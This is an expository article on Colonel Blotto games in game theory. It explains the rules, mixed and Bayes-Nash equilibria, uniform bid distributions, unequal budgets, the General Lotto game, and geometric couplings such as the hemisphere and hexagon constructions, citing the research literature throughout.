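# Colonel Blotto games: equilibrium strategies with symmetric valuations and private information

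## The rules of the game and what an equilibrium is

In a Colonel Blotto game, players simultaneously divide fixed budgets across several battlefields, and whoever commits the most to a battlefield wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, making it one of the oldest problems in game theory. A common example is an election campaign in which two candidates each split a fixed sum for advertising and rallies among regions without knowing how the other has split theirs, and whoever spends more in a region wins it.

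Accounts differ slightly on when Borel solved the game. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit his 1921 paper with a solution for two equal budgets and three equal battlefields. Laslier and Picard (2000), in *Distributive politics*, trace two solutions to a probability course that Borel gave in Paris in 1936–37 and that Jean Ville edited for publication in 1938. The game's name came later, from a research memorandum for the US Air Force, *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* by Gross and Wagner (1950), in which "Colonel Blotto and the enemy" attack hills of different value.

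### The rules

There are N players and n battlefields. Each player has a budget of 1, except in two-player games with unequal budgets, where the stronger player has 1 and the weaker has r ≤ 1. A bid, xⱼ, is the amount a player places on battlefield j, and a full list of bids (x₁, …, xₙ) is an allocation. A player's bids cannot be negative or add up to more than the budget. The highest bidder on battlefield j wins its value, vⱼ. Players who tie for the highest bid share the value equally, even if they all bid zero.

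Payoffs add across battlefields. When one player chooses allocation x and a single opponent chooses y, the first player receives

u(x, y) = v₁h(x₁, y₁) + … + vₙh(xₙ, yₙ),

where h is 1 if the player's bid is higher, ½ if the bids tie and 0 if it is lower. If both players put the same value on every battlefield, their payoffs always sum to the total value at stake. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses.

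Unspent money is worth nothing in this game, so a player never does worse by adding any leftover to one of the bids, as Bichler and Ghosh (2026) note in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*. We can therefore assume that players spend everything. This assumption fits an election campaign, where money left on election night does the candidate little good. It fits a research race less well, because a company keeps whatever part of its research budget it doesn't spend. Roberson and Kvasov (2010) analyze that case as a separate game in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*.

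The tie rule matters because sharing tied battlefields keeps the sum of payoffs constant. If both sides lose a tied battlefield instead, as in the variant that *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) examines, neither receives its value and the game is no longer constant-sum.

The classic game also assumes that each player wants to collect as much total value as possible. Some contests have an all-or-nothing goal instead. A presidential candidate, for example, wants enough states to win the Electoral College and gets nothing for a near miss. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) treat the two goals separately in their survey *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*. The goals coincide when there are two players with equal budgets and three battlefields of equal value. Neither player can outbid the other everywhere, so without ties one player wins two battlefields and the other wins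 one. A player who maximizes the expected number of wins therefore also maximizes the chance of winning two.

### Why a fixed allocation fails

In the smallest interesting case, two players each have a budget of 1 and compete for three battlefields worth 1 each. If the opponent bids (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), a good reply is (0, 0.55, 0.45). It gives up the first battlefield, where the opponent has put half the budget, and wins each of the other two by 0.25. An even split is no safer, since (0, 0.50, 0.50) beats (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) on two of the three battlefields.

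Every fixed allocation has a reply that wins two of the three battlefields. If the opponent's largest bid is m, the other two bids add up to at most 1 − m. A player who bids nothing against m can therefore match both of them and have at least m left to raise each bid slightly.

Suppose two fixed allocations were stable, meaning that neither player would gain by switching. Each player can get 2 by switching, so each must already be getting at least 2. Their payoffs would then total at least 4, but there are only three battlefields to win, so no such pair exists.

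The same count rules out stable fixed allocations for any larger number of equal battlefields, because the reply then wins n − 1 of them, which is more than half whenever n is greater than 2. The reply can differ only slightly from the allocation it beats. In Laslier and Picard's version, where each voter is a battlefield and each party's promises are bids, a party offers one voter slightly less than its rival does and spreads the difference over everyone else, so it loses one vote and wins all the others.

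The argument fails with two equal battlefields. If both players spend their whole budgets, outbidding the opponent on one battlefield means being outbid on the other, so each player gets exactly 1 however they divide their budgets.

### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

A player whose allocation the opponent can predict will lose two battlefields, so players need to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, from which the player draws one at random to play. A pure strategy is a single allocation chosen with certainty.

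Even crude randomizing reduces what an opponent can win. Suppose a player picks one of (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), each with probability ⅓. The player then bids ½ on any one battlefield with probability ⅔ and nothing with probability ⅓. An opponent can bid more than ½ on only one battlefield. A best reply, such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), wins the first battlefield for certain and each of the others with probability ⅓, for an expected payoff of 5/3, compared with the 2 available against any fixed allocation.

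A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy alone. With equal budgets and common values, each of the two players must get half the total value in any equilibrium, here 1.5. Either player could copy the other's strategy and get half on average, so neither can be getting less, and the two payoffs must sum to 3. A good reply to the three-way mixture earns 5/3, which is more than half, so it is not an equilibrium for both players to use that mixture. Some other mixtures hold every reply to at most 1.5, and they spread the bid on each battlefield evenly from zero to ⅔.

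John Nash's standard existence theorem does not cover Blotto games, because it requires finitely many pure strategies and a Blotto player has a continuum of them. Payoffs also jump at ties, where an arbitrarily small increase in a bid wins the whole battlefield instead of half. Laslier and Picard could not apply the general existence theorems directly, so they proved existence by exhibiting an optimal strategy. Bichler and Ghosh found that the conditions of theorems cited in two earlier papers can fail in this game, so they gave a direct proof for two players with common values. The jumps also explain the use of ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

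### One battlefield at a time

The calculation of 5/3 used only the mixture's probability of each bid on each battlefield, not which bids occur together. The probability distribution of a player's bid on a single battlefield is called the player's marginal distribution there. Because payoffs add across battlefields, a player's expected payoff from given bids depends only on the opponent's marginal distributions.

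A marginal distribution can be described by its cumulative distribution function G, where G(t) is the probability that the bid is t or less. In the mixture above, G(t) is ⅓ for 0 ≤ t < ½ and 1 for t ≥ ½. If ties have probability zero, a bid of s beats this opponent with probability G(s), so the value of the reply (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 1 + ⅓ + ⅓. If a tie is possible, the player's expected share is the average of G(s) and the probability that the opposing bid is strictly lower.

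With more than two players, a player must beat the highest of the other players' bids, whose cumulative distribution is F. If the N − 1 opponents bid independently and follow the same strategy, then F(t) = G(t)ᴺ⁻¹, where G is the cumulative distribution of each opponent's bid. For example, a bid of 0.2 wins with probability 1/9 against two opponents who both use the three-way mixture, compared with ⅓ against one.

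So each battlefield contributes to the payoff separately, but the budget limits the sum of the bids. Suppose the player kept the same marginal distributions but drew the three bids independently. No opponent's expected payoff would change, but with probability (⅔)³, or 8/27, all three bids would be ½, for a total of 1.5 on a budget of 1. The rules forbid this even though the average total is exactly 1, because the budget applies to every draw. To achieve given marginal distributions, a player therefore needs a joint distribution under which the total bid never exceeds the budget. Such a joint distribution is a coupling, and much of the theory of the game concerns whether one exists.

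### Private information

So far both players have known what each battlefield is worth to the other, but often they don't. Consider two firms, each with an advertising budget of 1, that compete in the north, south and west markets. Each firm values its favorite market at 6 and the other two at 1 each. Each firm's favorite is equally likely to be any of the three markets, independently of the other firm's. Each firm knows its own favorite but knows only these odds for its rival's.

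A player's type is what that player privately knows. Here there are three types, one for each possible favorite. A strategy is now a rule that assigns an allocation to every type, because a firm has to consider what its rival would do as each type. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of such rules, one for each player, in which no player of any type can gain by departing from the assigned allocation, given the other players' rules and the probabilities of their types.

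One possible rule is "put everything on your favorite." A rival who follows it bids 1 on any given market with probability ⅓ and 0 otherwise. If a firm facing this rival also follows the rule, it wins its favorite outright with probability ⅔ and ties otherwise, for an expected payoff of 6 × 5/6 = 5. In each of the other two markets, both firms bid 0 with probability ⅔ and share the value, which adds ⅓ per market. The firm's total expected payoff is 5⅔.

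A firm could deviate by moving a little of its bid from its favorite market to the other two. It would then win each of those markets whenever the rival left it empty, for an expected gain of ⅔. But it would lose its favorite whenever the rival bet everything there, where before it would have tied, for an expected loss of 6 × ⅓ × ½ = 1. The other deviations do worse, so the rule is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If the favorite were worth 3 instead of 6, the loss would fall to ½ while the gain remained ⅔, and the rule would no longer be an equilibrium. The gain and loss are equal when the favorite is worth 4.

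The result depends on the firms not knowing each other's preferences. If a firm that favors the north knew that its rival favored the south and would spend its whole budget there, it would move a small part of its own budget to the west and win both the north and the west outright.

In this equilibrium each type plays a fixed allocation, but the rival faces a random bid because it does not know the type. The rule converts H, the cumulative distribution of a firm's private value for one market, into G, the distribution of its bid there. A value of 6 becomes a bid of 1, and a value of 1 becomes a bid of 0. The budget constraint now has to hold for each type, which is easy here because every type has exactly one favorite market. With richer types it is a serious restriction, and Ewerhart and Kovenock (2021), in *A Class of N-Player Colonel Blotto Games with Multidimensional Private Information*,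 satisfy it by choosing special distributions of values.

A player's type can be a budget rather than a list of values. In *A Blotto game with Incomplete Information*, Adamo and Matros (2009) keep each player's budget private, while everyone knows what the battlefields are worth.

### Four kinds of symmetry

Papers on Blotto games often call their setting symmetric but mean different things by it. In *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020), "symmetric" means that the players have equal budgets, and "homogeneous" means that the battlefields have equal values. Ewerhart and Kovenock also call an equilibrium symmetric when all players follow the same rule. For the game itself, four conditions need separate names.

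| Condition | What is alike | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | The players' resources | Both have 1, instead of 1 and r |
| Equal battlefield values | The battlefields, to any one player | (1, 1, 1), instead of (3, 2, 1) |
| Common values | The players' valuations of each battlefield | Both hold (3, 2, 1), instead of one holding (1, 2, 3) |
| Symmetric private values | The odds, before anyone learns their type | Any market is equally likely to be either firm's favorite |

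The proof that no pair of fixed allocations is stable assumed equal budgets, equal battlefield values and common values. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, a stable pair can exist. Gross and Wagner showed that when budgets are equal but one of three hills is worth more than the other two together, each side should send its whole force to that hill. Ewerhart and Kovenock point out that a player with more than n times the budget of any rival can win every battlefield by dividing that budget evenly. When values differ between players but everyone knows them, the game is generally no longer constant-sum. *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games* (Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) identified the valuations for which such games have equilibria in fixed allocations.

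Private values are symmetric when all players draw their types from the same distribution and relabeling the battlefields leaves that distribution unchanged. One condition can hold without the other. In Adamo and Matros's game, players draw their budgets from one distribution, but the prizes they compete for may have quite different values. In *A Blotto Game with Multi-Dimensional Incomplete Information*, Kovenock and Roberson draw each player's list of values from a common joint distribution, which makes the players alike before the draw but does not by itself make the battlefields alike.

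This symmetry holds only before the values are drawn. A firm with values (6, 1, 1) may well face one with values (1, 6, 1), so each firm values the battlefields unequally and the two disagree about which matters most. Results for known, equal values do not automatically carry over to this game, even though both games are called symmetric.

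## Known values: why bids on each battlefield are uniformly distributed

When both players know what every battlefield is worth, their equilibrium bids on each battlefield are usually uniformly distributed, meaning that a player is equally likely to bid any amount between zero and some maximum. The proof takes only a few lines because the opponent's strategy affects a player's expected payoff only through its marginal distributions.

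### Equal budgets and equal battlefields

Suppose two players each have a budget of 1 and compete for n battlefields worth 1 each, where n is at least 3. Suppose also that the opponent's bid on each battlefield is uniform on [0, 2/n]. Each bid averages 1/n, so the average total is 1. With three battlefields, the bids run from 0 to ⅔.

Against this opponent, a bid of x wins with probability nx/2 if x is at most 2/n. A larger bid wins for certain, but nx/2 is then more than 1. The probability of winning is therefore never more than nx/2, whatever the bid. Adding over the battlefields, the average number that an allocation (x₁, …, xₙ) wins is at most

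(n/2)(x₁ + … + xₙ) ≤ n/2,

because the bids cannot add up to more than 1. No allocation wins more than half the battlefields on average, and so no mixture of allocations does either.

If both players bid this way, each wins half on average and neither can gain by switching, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires that a player can draw n such bids without ever exceeding the budget. With three or more equal battlefields there are many ways to do this, and some use a random point inside a triangle or another polygon.

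An allocation reaches the limit of n/2 if it spends the whole budget and bids no more than 2/n on any battlefield. With three battlefields, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (⅔, ⅓, 0) all win 1.5 battlefields on average. The allocation (1, 0, 0) wins only 1, because raising a bid from ⅔ to 1 doesn't increase the chance of winning.

### Why the chance of winning is proportional to the bid

Under other distributions, some bids win more often relative to their size than others, and the opponent can exploit this. Against the player described earlier, who bids ½ on two of three battlefields, chosen at random, and nothing on the third, a bid of 0.01 wins with probability ⅓. Raising the bid to 0.49 adds nothing, but another 0.02 makes the win certain. An opponent who bids only slightly more than 0 or slightly more than ½ can therefore win more than half the battlefields on average.

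*The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* contains an informal version of the general argument. If some bids offered a better chance of winning per unit of budget than others, a player could gain by making those bids slightly more often and the others slightly less often. No such gain exists in equilibrium, so the chance of winning must be proportional to the bid, up to some maximum θ. Therefore G(x) = x/θ, which is the uniform distribution on [0, θ]. The n bids average θ/2 and must add up to the budget of 1, so θ = 2/n.

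Roberson and Kvasov reach the same condition with calculus. They give the budget a shadow price, λ, which is the expected payoff that one more unit of budget would bring if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. On a battlefield worth v, a bid of x brings in vG(x) on average and uses up budget worth λx. If a player is willing to make many different bids, the difference vG(x) − λx must be the same for all of them, so its slope is zero:

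vG′(x) = λ.

G therefore rises at the constant rate λ/v, so the bids are again uniform. With n battlefields worth 1 each, λ is n/2. Roberson and Kvasov offer this derivation as intuition and prove the result separately, because the derivation ignores ties and assumes that the distributions are smooth and that the bids can be made to fit the budget.

### The link to all-pay auctions

The expression vG(x) − λx has the same form as a bidder's expected payoff in an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays their bid. Suppose two bidders both value the prize at w, and both know this. In equilibrium, each bids uniformly on [0, w]. A bid of x then wins with probability x/w, so the expected winnings are x, the same as the bid. Each bidder therefore breaks even on average at every bid up to w and has no reason to prefer one over another.

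A Blotto player behaves on each battlefield like an auction bidder whose prize is worth v/λ. With n equal battlefields, this is 1 ÷ (n/2), or 2/n, which is the top of the range found above. However, an auction bidder gives up money, while a Blotto player gives up the chance to use the same resources on another battlefield. The value of λ is also determined by the condition that average spending equals the budget, rather than set in advance.

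### Battlefields of different value

The proof changes very little when some battlefields are worth more than others, as long as both players agree on the values. From here on, let the values add up to 1, so that a payoff is a share of the total. The opponent now bids uniformly on [0, 2vⱼ] on battlefield j. A bid of xⱼ wins vⱼ with probability at most xⱼ/(2vⱼ), so the value cancels out and the bid earns at most xⱼ/2 on average. No allocation therefore earns more than ½ in total. Gross and Wagner used essentially this bound in 1950 to verify their solution for three battlefields of different value.

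If three battlefields are worth 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, bids on them are uniformly distributed from 0 to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 respectively, so the average bid on each battlefield equals its value. A bid of 0.1 wins the most valuable battlefield with probability 1/9 and the least valuable with probability 1/4. The expected gain is 0.05 in both cases, so a player has no reason to favor either battlefield.

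The uniform bids stop working if one battlefield is worth more than half the total. With values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, bids on the largest battlefield would have to run up to 1.2, more than the whole budget. Gross and Wagner found that with equal budgets, both players bid their whole budget on the largest battlefield. A player who moved anything away from it would lose the tie there, worth 0.3, and gain at most 0.2 from winning the other two outright. If the largest battlefield is worth exactly half the total, the gain and the loss are equal, so the uniform bids and bidding everything on the largest battlefield are both optimal.

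### Unequal budgets

When the weaker player has a budget of r < 1, the stronger player still bids uniformly on [0, 2vⱼ]. The weaker player bids zero on battlefield j with probability 1 − r and otherwise bids uniformly on the same range. The weaker player's bids then total r on average.

Bichler and Ghosh give a short proof that these bids are in equilibrium whenever both players can keep them within budget. Each unit that the weaker player spends earns at most ½, as before, so no allocation earns that player more than r/2. On battlefield j, the stronger player's bid xⱼ wins with probability at most (1 − r) + rxⱼ/(2vⱼ), so it earns at most

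vⱼ(1 − r) + rxⱼ/2.

Summed over all battlefields, this is at most 1 − r + r/2 = 1 − r/2. The two limits add up to 1, the total value available. If both players use the bids described, neither can get more than their limit, so each gets exactly their limit.

On average, the weaker player gives up battlefields worth a share 1 − r of the total value. It competes for the rest on equal terms and wins half of that value, so its payoff is r/2.

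With r = 0.8 and five equal battlefields, the stronger player's bids are uniform on [0, 0.4]. The weaker player bids zero on each battlefield with probability 0.2 and otherwise bids uniformly on the same range, so its average bid is 0.16. On average, the weaker player wins two battlefields and the stronger wins three. The weaker player could also average two wins by bidding 0.16 everywhere, or by bidding 0.4 on two battlefields and zero on the other three.

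The stronger player should bid at least a tiny amount on every battlefield, so as to win all those that the weaker player abandons. For example, the allocation (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) wins only 2.8 battlefields on average, because it ties on some that the smallest positive bid would have won.

The weaker player does better by giving up battlefields at random than by bidding a little less everywhere. If this player instead bid uniformly on [0, 0.32] on all five, which uses the same budget on average, the stronger player could bid 0.2 on each and win each with probability 0.625, for an average of 3.125 battlefields instead of 3.

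The all-pay auction also explains this pattern. When two bidders value a prize differently, the one with the higher value bids uniformly between zero and the lower value. The other bids zero with probability 1 minus the ratio of the lower value to the higher, and otherwise bids uniformly on the same range. In the Blotto game, the shadow price is ½ for the weaker player and r/2 for the stronger, who has more to spend and so gains less from an extra unit. A battlefield worth v is therefore like a prize worth 2v to the weaker player and 2v/r to the stronger. The ratio of the lower value to the higher is r, so the weaker player bids zero with probability 1 − r.

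### The General Lotto game

The General Lotto game has the same rules as Colonel Blotto, except that a player's total bid has to stay within the budget only on average. A player with a budget of 1 may bid 1.5 in total on one draw if they bid less on others. Players can then choose their bids on different battlefields independently, and can use any marginal distributions whose average total is within the budget.

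The proofs above use the total amount bid to limit what a player can earn. If that total stays within the budget on average, the limits still hold for expected payoffs. The uniform bids, with the weaker player's extra chance of zero, are therefore an equilibrium of the General Lotto game for any budgets and any common values. This includes the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for which these bids are not an equilibrium of the Blotto game. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, show that with common values no other marginal distributions are in equilibrium. Paarporn and Marden point out that the General Lotto game, unlike the Blotto game, has a complete solution for all budgets and values.

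A solution to the General Lotto game also solves the Blotto game if each player's bids can be coupled so that every draw stays within the budget. Every Blotto strategy is allowed in General Lotto, so a strategy that no General Lotto player can exploit is also safe against every Blotto player. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, prove that with common values such couplings exist for both players exactly when no battlefield is worth more than r/2. The harder part of the proof is showing that this condition is sufficient. It is necessary because the weaker player's bids on battlefield j run up to 2vⱼ, which must not exceed r.

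Kovenock and Roberson also solve the General Lotto game with player-specific values. On every battlefield, each player still acts like an all-pay bidder whose prize is their own value divided by their own shadow price. Bids therefore remain uniform, except that one player may bid zero with positive probability, and that player can differ between battlefields.

With player-specific values, however, more than one pair of shadow prices can balance both budgets, and the resulting equilibria can have different payoffs. In one of Kovenock and Roberson's examples, two players have equal budgets and place the same value on battlefields that make up a tenth of the total value. Each of the other battlefields is worth nine times as much to one player as to the other, and each player places the higher value on half of them. This game has five equilibria. In one, both players get 0.82 of the total value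 by their own valuations. In the two most unequal, one player gets 0.93 and the other 0.54.

### Are these the only equilibrium bids?

Gross and Wagner suspected that with equal budgets and three equal battlefields, all optimal strategies have uniform marginal distributions, but could not prove it. Brian Roberson proved it in 2006 as part of a more general result for three or more equal battlefields. If r is greater than 2/n, every equilibrium has the marginal distributions described above, though players can still differ in how they combine their bids across battlefields.

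The threshold of 2/n comes from applying Perchet and colleagues' condition to equal battlefields, each worth 1/n. The weaker player competes for nr battlefields on average, which falls to two when r = 2/n. At that point, the highest bid takes up the weaker player's whole budget. Below the threshold, the highest bids in the General Lotto solution exceed that budget.

For r between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, the weaker player still competes for two battlefields on average. This player bids zero on a given battlefield with probability 1 − 2/n and otherwise bids uniformly on [0, r]. One way to do this is to choose two battlefields at random and split the budget between them at a random point. The stronger player never needs to bid more than r. In the equilibrium that Roberson constructed, this player bids exactly r with probability 2/(nr) − 1 and otherwise bids uniformly on [0, r]. The weaker player's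 expected share of the total value is

2/n − 2/(n²r).

With five battlefields and r = 0.3, for example, the weaker player bids zero on a given battlefield with probability 0.6, and the stronger player bids exactly 0.3 with probability ⅓. The weaker player wins an average of ⅔ of a battlefield across all five. With the same budget in the General Lotto game, the weaker player would win ¾ of a battlefield, so having to stay within budget on every draw lowers the player's expected total by 1/12 of a battlefield.

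The rule for ties matters in this range, as Kovenock and Roberson (2008) note in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*. If the players shared ties equally, the weaker player could bid all 0.3 on one battlefield, winning outright with probability ⅔ and tying with probability ⅓, for an average of ⅚ of a battlefield instead of ⅔. The stronger player would respond by bidding slightly more than 0.3, but there is no smallest bid above 0.3. To avoid this problem, Roberson's solution awards ties at r to the stronger player.

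Roberson's *Errata* (2010) corrects two points in the original paper. The original placed r = 2/n in the upper range, but it belongs in the lower one. It also stated that both players' marginal distributions are unique in the lower range, but the proof establishes this only for the weaker player, because the stronger player's distribution need not be continuous there. The expected payoffs are still unique, as they are in any two-player constant-sum game that has an equilibrium.

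If r is between 1/n and 1/(n − 1), the stronger player can match the weaker player's entire budget on all but one battlefield, and the equilibrium takes another form. If r is 1/n or less, the stronger player can match that budget on every battlefield and wins them all, assuming ties at r go to the stronger player.

### Two battlefields

Players have far less room to vary their bids with two battlefields than with three, and their bids need not be uniformly distributed. If the battlefields are equally valuable and the budgets are equal, every way of spending the full budget does equally well, so uniformly distributed bids are only one equilibrium among many.

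With two battlefields, the threshold 2/n is 1, so if the budgets are unequal, the weaker player is below it and uniform bids are impossible. Gross and Wagner found that the players can instead choose from a few evenly spaced bids. For example, if the battlefields are equally valuable and the budgets are 1 and 0.7, they can bid as follows, choosing each row with probability ⅓.

| Stronger player's bids | Weaker player's bids |
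|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0 |

To see why this is an equilibrium, let the weaker player bid y on the first battlefield and 0.7 − y on the second. The stronger player always wins at least one battlefield, and wins both if their first bid is between y and y + 0.3. The stronger player's three possible bids are 0.3 apart, so for any y, either exactly one of them falls inside this interval or two fall on its ends and each produces a tie. In both cases, the stronger player wins 4/3 battlefields on average.

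The weaker player's three possible bids are spaced 0.35 apart, slightly more than the difference between the budgets. Any allocation by the stronger player can therefore win both battlefields against at most one of the three, which limits the stronger player to 4/3 battlefields on average. The weaker player wins the other ⅔, compared with 0.7 in the General Lotto game.

For other budgets, let m be the largest whole number for which m(1 − r) ≤ 1. Each player then needs only m different allocations, and the stronger player wins 1 + 1/m battlefields on average. Payoffs therefore change in steps. Any r from ⅔ up to but not including ¾ gives m = 3, so raising the weaker budget from 0.70 to 0.74 does not change the payoffs, but raising it to 0.75 reduces the stronger player's average from 4/3 to 5/4.

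If one battlefield is worth more than the other, the players can still use the same evenly spaced bids, but no longer with equal probability. The stronger player concentrates more often on the more valuable battlefield, and the weaker player on the less valuable one.

There are other equilibrium strategies besides Gross and Wagner's. In the example, the stronger player could just as well bid 0.15, 0.45 or 0.75 on the first battlefield. In *Waging simple wars*, Macdonell and Mastronardi (2015) describe the complete set of equilibria for two battlefields with known values and extend the analysis to games in which the resource constraint is not a simple sum.

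## Known values: joint allocations that always add up to the budget

To bid uniformly on each battlefield, a player needs a joint distribution of bids (a coupling) that keeps their total within the budget. With three equal battlefields, independent draws would exceed the budget half the time. Roberson's *The Colonel Blotto game* showed how to find the equilibrium marginal distributions first and the coupling afterwards.

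When budgets are equal, every draw from the coupling must use the whole budget, because the bids total 1 on average and can never total more than 1. A higher bid on one battlefield therefore means a lower total on the others. With n equal battlefields, the average correlation between pairs of bids is −1/(n − 1). With three battlefields, the correlation is exactly −½ for every pair, whichever coupling the player uses.

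### A recipe for three equal battlefields

One coupling is simple enough to check by hand. Draw a number t uniformly from [0, ⅓] and form the three bids

t, t + ⅓ and ⅔ − 2t.

The three bids add up to 1 for every t. If t is 0.1, for example, they are 0.1, 0.433 and 0.467. The player then rotates the bids at random, so that each battlefield is equally likely to receive any of the three.

The marginal distribution of the bid on each battlefield is uniform on [0, ⅔]. With probability ⅓ the bid is t, which covers the lower half of this range evenly. With probability ⅓ it is t + ⅓, which covers the upper half evenly, and with probability ⅓ it is ⅔ − 2t, which covers the whole range evenly. An interval of length δ within either half therefore contains the bid with probability ⅓ × 3δ + ⅓ × 1.5δ = 1.5δ, regardless of its position.

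Knowing this method does not help the opponent. If one bid is 0.1, the other two must be either 0.433 and 0.467 or 0.283 and 0.617, but the opponent has to choose their own bids before seeing any of these.

### Pairs of battlefields

An even number of equal battlefields allows a simpler method. Group the battlefields into pairs. For each pair, draw y uniformly from [−1, 1] and bid

(1 + y)/n and (1 − y)/n.

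Each bid is uniform on [0, 2/n], and the two bids in each pair always add up to 2/n, so the n/2 pairs use exactly the budget. The player can draw a separate y for each pair or link the draws in any way that leaves each y uniform.

If n is odd, the player can use the t recipe on three battlefields, multiplying each of those bids by 3/n, and pair up the rest. With five battlefields, the group of three gets 0.6 of the budget and the remaining pair gets 0.4.

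The weaker player can sometimes use the same method. In the earlier example with five battlefields and r = 0.8, it can abandon one battlefield at random and pair up the other four. This gives the required 0.2 chance of bidding zero on each battlefield. Each pair receives 0.4, so the total is always 0.8. More generally, if nr is a whole number of at least 2, the weaker player can pick nr battlefields at random and play as if the game consisted only of them.

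### The hemisphere

Gross and Wagner found a geometric coupling for two players with equal budgets and three battlefields of different value. It works as follows.

1. Draw a triangle whose sides are as long as the three values, so that each side stands for one battlefield.
2. Draw the circle that touches all three sides from the inside, and place a hemisphere on it.
3. Choose a point at random from the surface of the hemisphere, with equal areas equally likely, and drop it straight down to a point P inside the circle.
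4. Join P to the corners, which cuts the triangle into three smaller ones, and split the budget in proportion to their areas.

The three areas always make up the whole triangle, so the bids always add up to the budget. The bids are uniform because the surface area of a sphere between two parallel planes that cut it depends only on how far apart the planes are. The distance from P to a given side equals the distance from the random point to the upright plane through that side, which touches the sphere. Equal steps in this distance correspond to equal areas of the hemisphere, so the distance is uniform between zero and the circle's diameter.

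Let ρ be the circle's radius and h the distance from P to the side of length vⱼ. The small triangle on that side has area vⱼh/2. The whole triangle has area ρ/2 because its sides add up to 1. The bid is the ratio of the two areas, vⱼh/ρ. Since h is uniform on [0, 2ρ], the bid is uniform on [0, 2vⱼ], as equilibrium requires.

With values of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the center of the circle gives bids equal to the values. The point where the circle touches the longest side gives bids of 0, 0.667 and 0.333. This is the only allocation in the construction that has a bid of 0 on the most valuable battlefield, because the circle touches each side only once.

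The hemisphere is steep near its rim, so much of its surface lies above the outer part of the disk. Half of all draws put P in an outer ring that covers only a quarter of the disk's area. Choosing P uniformly from the disk itself would not work, because it would produce middling bids too often.

A triangle with these sides exists only if the largest value is less than half the total. If it is more than half, both players put everything on the most valuable battlefield, as described earlier.

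### The hexagon and the snowflakes

When three battlefields are equally valuable, each allocation corresponds to a point in an equilateral triangle of height 1, whose distances from the three sides are the three bids. The allocations with no bid above ⅔ form a regular hexagon with corners at (0, ⅓, ⅔) and the five other orderings of those numbers.

The hemisphere uses only the disk inside this hexagon, but Gross and Wagner also describe a solution that uses the entire hexagon. Its probability density is zero at the center, constant along the perimeter, and increases linearly from the center to any point on the perimeter. They leave readers to check that the bids are uniform.

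One way to check is to think of the hexagon as a set of nested hexagons, each a copy of the full one shrunk by a factor s between 0 and 1. The density on a copy is proportional to s, and so is the length of its perimeter, so s has density 3s². Given s, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on that copy's perimeter. Now rescale the bid on the first battlefield to z = 3x₁ − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. On one of the copy's six sides z equals s, on the opposite side it equals −s, and along the other four it moves evenly between these values. The density of the absolute value of z, written a, is therefore

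⅓ × 3a² + ⅔ × ∫ₐ¹ (1/s) 3s² ds = a² + (1 − a²) = 1.

The density is the same at every a, and positive and negative z are equally likely, so the bid is uniform.

The player can also replace the hexagon with six smaller ones, each a third as wide, placed in its corners. The player then rolls a die to choose one and draws a point from it in the same way. For any battlefield, two of the six cover the lowest third of the range of bids, two the middle third and two the highest. The thirds are equally likely and bids are uniform within each, so bids are still uniform overall.

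Each small hexagon has a ninth of the original area, so the six together cover two-thirds of it. Repeating the replacement produces shapes that Gross and Wagner called "snowflakes." After ten rounds, the player uses less than 2% of the original hexagon's area, and further rounds can make that area as small as desired. A small hemisphere with the same probability can also replace any of the small hexagons.

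The limit of this process can be written in base 3. At each place after the point, the three battlefields receive the digits 0, 1 and 2 in an independent random order, and each bid is ⅔ of the resulting number. Each battlefield is equally likely to get any of the three digits at each place, so its number is uniform between 0 and 1. The three digits at each place add up to 3, so the three numbers add up to 1.5 and the bids add up to 1.

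An equilibrium strategy can use even fewer allocations. Weinstein (2012), in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, gives an equilibrium for three battlefields whose support, the set of allocations the player may use, is one-dimensional. His construction also extends to more battlefields. The t recipe has a one-dimensional support too, because its allocations lie on the three line segments that join (0, ⅓, ⅔), (⅓, ⅔, 0) and (⅔, 0, ⅓).

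### Polygons for more battlefields

For n equal battlefields, Gross and Wagner replace the triangle with a regular polygon with one side per battlefield. The player again picks a random point on a hemisphere, drops it onto the polygon, and splits the budget in proportion to the point's distances from the sides. Laslier and Picard call this the disk solution. They credit Borel's course with both the three-battlefield version and the hexagon.

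If the circle has radius 1/n, the distances are themselves the bids. For a point at distance d from the center, in direction θ, the bid on battlefield k is

xₖ = 1/n − d cos(θ − 2π(k − 1)/n).

The cosines sum to zero over the sides of the polygon, so the bids total 1. Any two bids determine all the others, for any number of battlefields, unless they belong to opposite sides.

With more than three battlefields, different orders of the sides give different equilibria. A point close to one side also tends to be close to the neighboring sides, so neighboring battlefields receive similar bids. Laslier and Picard count (n − 1)!/2 different orders for n battlefields, which is one for three battlefields, 12 for five and 181,440 for ten. A player can also choose among these orders at random.

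If n is even, opposite sides of the polygon are parallel and their bids add up to 2/n, so the disk solution is a form of the pairing method. With four battlefields, the polygon is a square and the bids are (1 ± y₁)/4 and (1 ± y₂)/4, where y₁² + y₂² is at most 1. If the player bids nothing on one battlefield, the opposite one gets ½ and the other two get ¼ each. If the pairs were independent, those other two could split the remaining ½ in any way.

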